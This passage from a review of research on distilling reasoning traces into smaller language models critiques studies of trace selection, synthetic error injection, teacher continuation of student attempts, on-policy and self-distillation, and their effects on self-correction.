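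Selection with RHD did better than random selection in seven of the ten comparisons and equally well in one. Random selection did better in the other two, which were GPQA main with 20% of the data and GPQA extended with 50%.

These differences are too small for a firm conclusion, and Sun and colleagues give no error bars. On MATH500, the selected half beat the random half by 14 problems out of 500, but the standard error of that difference is about 16 problems if the two results are independent. On AIME 2024, scores of 0.200 and 0.033 mean six problems and one problem out of 30. The GPQA results are even less informative, because they all fall between 0.187 and 0.266, and guessing among the four options would score about 0.25.

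Sun and colleagues suggest that the full set gave poor results because it included hallucinated or low-quality traces. But a random fifth of the set should contain about the same proportion of bad traces, and it did better than the full set on four of the five tests and equally well on the other. Chance or the larger amount of training could explain the full set's worse results just as well.

It is also unclear what the team did. They name DeepSeek's smallest student as the model they trained in the text, but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in the table. The table is probably right, because its first row matches the scores they report elsewhere for the Qwen model. They also write that they sorted the traces by RHD score in descending order and took the top ones. A high score means a trace is probably faulty, so this would have selected the worst traces, and the description may be wrong.

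A bigger problem is that they developed RHD on persuasive traces with wrong answers, while every trace in this experiment had a right answer. They don't report how well RHD finds faulty reasoning in traces with right answers. As with GRPO-R, they measured only accuracy, not the student's checks.

### Selecting traces the student can follow

Student models distilled from AM-Thinking still recovered poorly from bad reasoning, even though their training traces were selected by final answer. When Li, Cao and colleagues compared training on traces with right answers and traces with wrong ones, accuracy differed only modestly.

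In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a measure called prefix recovery, which depends on the student as well as the trace. They give the student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and sample four continuations from each point. Prefix recovery is the share of these twelve continuations that reach the right answer. It differs from recoverability because the student starts from correct text.

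How hard a correct trace is to follow can depend on the student model. For the same 1,000 correct traces, prefix recovery averaged 71.0% in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, 85.5% in one with 1.7 billion and 91.9% in one with 4 billion. The team had classified half of the traces as fragile beforehand. The smallest model completed the fragile traces 48.0% of the time and the others 94.0% of the time, while the largest completed the fragile ones 84.8% of the time.

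The team also compared plain imitation with logit distillation, in which the student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities. On the StepHard test, logit distillation scored 15.8 points higher than plain imitation when the training traces were fragile and 8.8 points higher when they were stable. Apparently, a student that can't easily follow its teacher's steps gains more from the probabilities the teacher assigned to other tokens.

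Li, Guo and colleagues suggest using prefix recovery to decide which traces to rewrite or simplify, but their main experiments compare training methods and do not compare selected traces with unselected ones. Keeping only the traces that a student can easily continue could even be harmful. A small model may find it hard to continue passages where the teacher finds and fixes a mistake, and the filter would then remove examples the student needs.

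### Teaching repair with artificial errors

Filtered traces contain few mistakes followed by corrections, so another remedy is to add some. This has worked in self-driving research, where a car trained only on good driving drifted towards the edge of its lane. Researchers fixed the drift by randomly shifting the camera position in the training data and teaching the car to steer back. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, December 2025) reports an attempt to do the same for reasoning.

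They replaced a correct step in a trace with three steps: a wrong version, the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake", and the correct version. They left the wrong step out of the loss, so training didn't directly teach the model to write it. In the tile example, the student would learn to write the correction after "74" but not the "74" itself.

The team trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training traces contained one to four artificial errors. The team also trained a second copy of each model on error-free traces only.

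The artificial errors raised accuracy by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku, two models gained about 10 points and the third gained nothing. To find out why the gains were so small, the team cut traces off just after an error and let the models continue. Some errors were artificial, and others were natural errors made by the copies trained on error-free traces. The table gives three examples of how often the continuations mentioned a mistake.

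| Model and task | Artificial errors (%) | Natural errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, multiplication | 100 | 78 |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, Sudoku | 94 | 8 |

Models often failed to fix a mistake even after flagging it. On multiplication, the Qwen model corrected 99% of artificial errors but only 40% of natural ones. In a quarter of its failures on natural errors, it repeated the original wrong step.

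The artificial errors were realistic. Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 of them for each of 100 natural multiplication errors, and for at least 95% of the natural errors, exactly the same wrong step appeared among the artificial ones. The two kinds differ in when they occur. A model makes a natural error where it assigns the wrong step a high probability, and it may do so again when it checks that step. A model that computes 6 × 14 as 74 may detect an inserted "6 × 14 = 31", but it will probably get 74 again when it checks its own answer.

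The team also considered whether the models failed because checking a multiplication is about as hard as doing it. They chose Sudoku because a move is much easier to check than to find. The Qwen model still recognised only 8% of natural errors in Sudoku, so the difficulty of checking can't be the whole explanation.

This matters for ordinary distillation because the corrections in a teacher's trace are of the teacher's mistakes. A student could learn to correct those without learning to correct its own. However, the models tested were very small and the tasks were simple. Wu and colleagues argue that their results help explain why reinforcement learning works, but they didn't train a model with reinforcement learning for comparison. They also didn't count false alarms, in which a model announces a mistake after a correct step.

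Dixit, Liang and Telang (2026), in *Project Aletheia*, used mistakes that a teacher model made while solving problems. They prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve logic problems by finding true or false values that satisfy a set of constraints. The teacher had to propose values, check them, write a marker when it found a conflict, and backtrack. A program confirmed the final values in 496 of 500 traces. The team trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the original traces and another on a control set, which was the same traces with the conflicts and backtracking removed.

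On 40 new problems, the student trained on mistakes and repairs backtracked twice, and the control student never did. Dixit and colleagues don't report how many problems either student solved. Their count also favours the first student, because a response had to contain the conflict marker to count as backtracking, and the marker appeared only in that student's training data.

The paper's sample trace contains a doubtful repair. The student sets a variable to false because the first constraint requires it, then finds that this violates the second constraint. It backtracks and sets the variable to true, which violates the first constraint as the trace describes it. The example therefore shows that the student has learned the format of a repair, but not that it can correct an error.

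### Continuing from the student's own attempt

In another approach, the teacher corrects mistakes that the student itself makes. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (September 2026), Luo, Wei and colleagues developed such a method for terminal agents, language models that work on a computer by typing commands.

They first measured how well ten existing agents check their work. For each attempt, they found the first complete solution, recreated the state of the computer at that point, and ran the official test to see whether there was an error for the agent to find.

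The agents checked their first solution in 99.5% of cases, but caught only 61.4% of the wrong solutions and fixed 49.4% of those they caught. Solutions that they flagged as wrong contained an error 92.7% of the time, but solutions that passed the check were correct only 51.5% of the time.

The training method has five steps:

1. The student works on a task until it has a complete solution, right or wrong.
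2. A stronger teacher, GLM-5.2, takes over with the same history and the same state of the computer. A temporary instruction tells it to check the solution, repair any defects and check again.
3. The official test judges the result, and the team keeps only successful attempts.
4. The team deletes the temporary instruction.
5. The student trains on the teacher's part. Its own part stays in the context but doesn't count towards the loss.

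For comparison, the team trained the same students on attempts the teacher wrote from start to finish, using the same tasks and number of examples (about 7,500). The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on TerminalBench2.1, which resembles the training tasks, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems that differ from them.

| Student | Training | TerminalBench2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
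|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 26.6 | 62.0 |
| | Teacher's full attempts | 27.7 | 36.1 |
| | Teacher continues student's attempts | 36.3 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 46.4 | 70.5 |
| | Teacher's full attempts | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| | Teacher continues student's attempts | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | None | 38.2 | 65.7 |
| | Teacher's full attempts | 45.3 | 53.5 |
| | Teacher continues student's attempts | 49.8 | 70.0 |

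Continuing the student's attempts worked better than imitating full attempts on both tests for all three students. Imitating full attempts made every student worse at the unfamiliar problems, by as much as 25.9 points. Training on another model's chat answers had similarly harmed mathematical reasoning.

Luo and colleagues also found that the gain on TerminalBench had two sources. On average, first solutions were right 5.5 percentage points more often than before training, and the net improvement after the first solution grew by 7.2 points. Their averages imply that the students originally corrected about 24% of wrong first solutions, after subtracting the right ones they spoiled. This net rate rose to about 29% with full imitation and 35% with the new method. The students therefore got better at recovering from errors, though these figures don't show whether they improved at finding errors,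 repairing them, or both.

To test whether the source of the first attempt matters, the team varied which model wrote it and trained the 9-billion-parameter student only on the teacher's continuations. The student solved 33.3% of tasks after training with its own attempts, 31.5% and 31.8% with attempts from the two larger Qwen models, and 29.2% with the teacher's. This order is consistent with students needing training examples that contain their own mistakes. However, each figure is an average of three runs with standard deviations of 1.4 to 5.1 points, so the evidence is only suggestive.

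The method may also teach some useless checks. When the student's first solution was already right, the official test result is the same whether the check was careful or empty, and the team kept these cases in the training data. On tasks that all three versions could solve, the trained students wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text as before, although in fewer turns. An agent can also run a program and see it fail, whereas a model that checks mathematics in its own trace usually has only its own judgement to rely on.

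### On-policy distillation

In the method above, the teacher still writes the text that the student learns to reproduce. On-policy distillation uses the student's own text instead. At each position, both models assign probabilities to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

> L = average over texts y written by the student of Σ_t D( p_student(· | q, y_<t), p_teacher(· | q, y_<t) )

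Here q is the question, y_<t is the student's text before position t, and D is a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, such as Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Suppose the student writes "6 × 14 = 74". A good teacher would give "74" a very low probability in the same context, so training makes the student less likely to write it. At the next position, the teacher might give "Wait" a high probability, which trains the student to react to its own error. Ordinary distillation trains this reaction only if the teacher happened to make the same error.

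The method depends on the teacher's ability to detect errors. If the teacher rates "74" as plausible, it will teach the student to continue. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) also note in *Negative Self-Distillation* that, in practice, the teacher must be stronger than the student and compatible with the way the student divides text into tokens. Self-distillation avoids these requirements by using a copy of the student as the teacher and giving it extra information, such as the correct solution.

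### A verifier that has seen the solution

In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) used self-distillation to train a model directly to check solutions. They observed that a model often can't find the flaw in a wrong solution by itself but can when it is also shown a correct solution, because it then only has to compare the two.

Their system has a generator that solves problems and a verifier that accepts or rejects each solution and writes feedback. After a rejection, the generator revises its solution, for up to 20 rounds. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B for both.

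During training, the student verifier receives the problem and the generator's attempt, and the teacher verifier also receives the correct solution. The student writes a verdict and feedback, and on-policy distillation moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. The student also gets a reward for correct verdicts. After training, it checks attempts without the correct solution.

Wu and Raghunathan tested the system on hard problems, which Qwen3-8B solved less than 20% of the time, and on the hardest ones, which it had failed in all of its 32 trial attempts. On science questions, the percentages of right answers were as follows:

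| Verifier | Hard | Hardest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| Untrained | 11.4 | 2.1 |
| Trained | 42.4 | 21.0 |

The untrained verifier made almost no difference, as one would expect from ineffective checks. On hard mathematics problems, the trained verifier raised accuracy to 27.4%, compared with 20.6% for the untrained one. On the hardest problems, accuracy reached 5.5%.

Wu and Raghunathan also trained a verifier with ordinary supervised learning on feedback that the teacher had written while looking at the correct solution. This brought no gain in mathematics. The feedback came from the same well-informed teacher, so the failure is unlikely to be due to a lack of good checks to imitate. The successful verifier was also rewarded for correct verdicts, but that reward alone helped only slightly. This suggests that a student may fail to learn checking from text even when the checks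 are good, though Wu and Raghunathan say they are not claiming that supervised training is worse in general.

Training improved the verifier's feedback as well as its verdicts. When the team replaced all verdicts with the true ones, scores on hard mathematics problems were still 3.2 points higher with the trained verifier's feedback than with the untrained verifier's.

They then took a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and continued training it with the verifier's feedback between attempts. The reward still depended only on the final answer. When tested without any verifier, the generator's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard mathematics problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The same amount of further training without feedback did not improve accuracy.

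So an outcome reward can still improve reasoning when the model gets informative feedback along the way. Most of this gain didn't require the trained verifier. When the generator commented on its own solutions during training, its average first-attempt accuracy across the two sets rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared to 31.2% with the trained verifier.

This approach needs correct solutions for training. The verifier is a separate step with its own prompt, so the results don't show that a model would get better at the checks it writes in the middle of a trace.

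### When the teacher already knows the answer

Self-distillation can harm a student that learns to imitate solutions instead of critiques. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues found that it often shortens traces and raises accuracy, but that in mathematics it can shorten them and lower accuracy. They observed drops of up to 40% across Qwen3-8B, Olmo3-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, the model Sun and colleagues had examined for spurious verification.

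Kim and colleagues attribute the decline to the student no longer expressing uncertainty. A teacher that can see the answer has little need to express uncertainty, so the student learns to reason without doing so, even though it won't have the answer on new problems. They varied how much information the teacher received and how many kinds of task the training covered. When the teacher had a lot of information and the range of tasks was narrow, the student improved quickly on familiar problems but got worse at unfamiliar ones, where expressing doubt and changing course would have helped.

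The chemistry student model may have stopped using phrases that signal reconsideration for the same reason, since its teacher had been given the correct product. Its accuracy still rose, though this was on the kind of task it had been trained on.

These results are consistent with the success of self-trained verification, because knowing the answer helps a verifier find the error in someone else's attempt but lets a solver skip looking for errors. The results also suggest that developers should be careful about deleting every check that looks useless. Expressions of doubt that change nothing on easy problems may keep a model open to other approaches on harder ones, much as unnecessary checks can guard against errors.

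### Training away from careless reasoning

Pei and colleagues responded to this problem in September 2026 by training a student to move away from a bad teacher instead of towards a good one. Their method needs no correct answers.

The student first solves a problem and then writes an instruction that would make a solver reason badly about that problem, for example by being careless. A frozen copy of the model that receives this instruction is the negative teacher. Another frozen copy sees only the problem and serves as a reference. For each token that the student writes, the method compares the probabilities that the two copies assign to it:

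> G = max(0, p_negative − p_reference)

The main term of the loss is G / (2 − p), where p is the student's probability for the token. Training lowers p when G is positive. A second, much smaller term keeps the student close to the reference copy.

In the tile example, the student might write "So" straight after "6 × 14 = 74" and continue to the subtraction. If the careless copy gives "So" a probability of 0.6 and the reference copy gives it 0.3, G is 0.3, and the student becomes less likely to move on immediately. If both copies give a full stop a probability of 0.9, G is 0 and there is no penalty. Without this comparison, training would also discourage ordinary words and punctuation, which are likely in both careful and careless reasoning.

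Average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems rose by 2.3 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 7.5 points for the 4-billion model and 6.0 points for the 8-billion model. These gains were larger than those from self-distillation with correct solutions. However, the main results come from tests with Qwen3's long reasoning switched off, so they provide little evidence about the checks in long traces.

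Pei and colleagues also report that their method preserves and strengthens self-correction. More frequent use of words such as "wait" would not establish this, as the student trained on shuffled steps showed. Higher accuracy would not establish it either, because the model may simply make fewer mistakes that need correcting. A more direct test would be to train the same student with each of these methods, insert the same errors into its traces, and count the errors it repairs and the correct steps it makes wrong.
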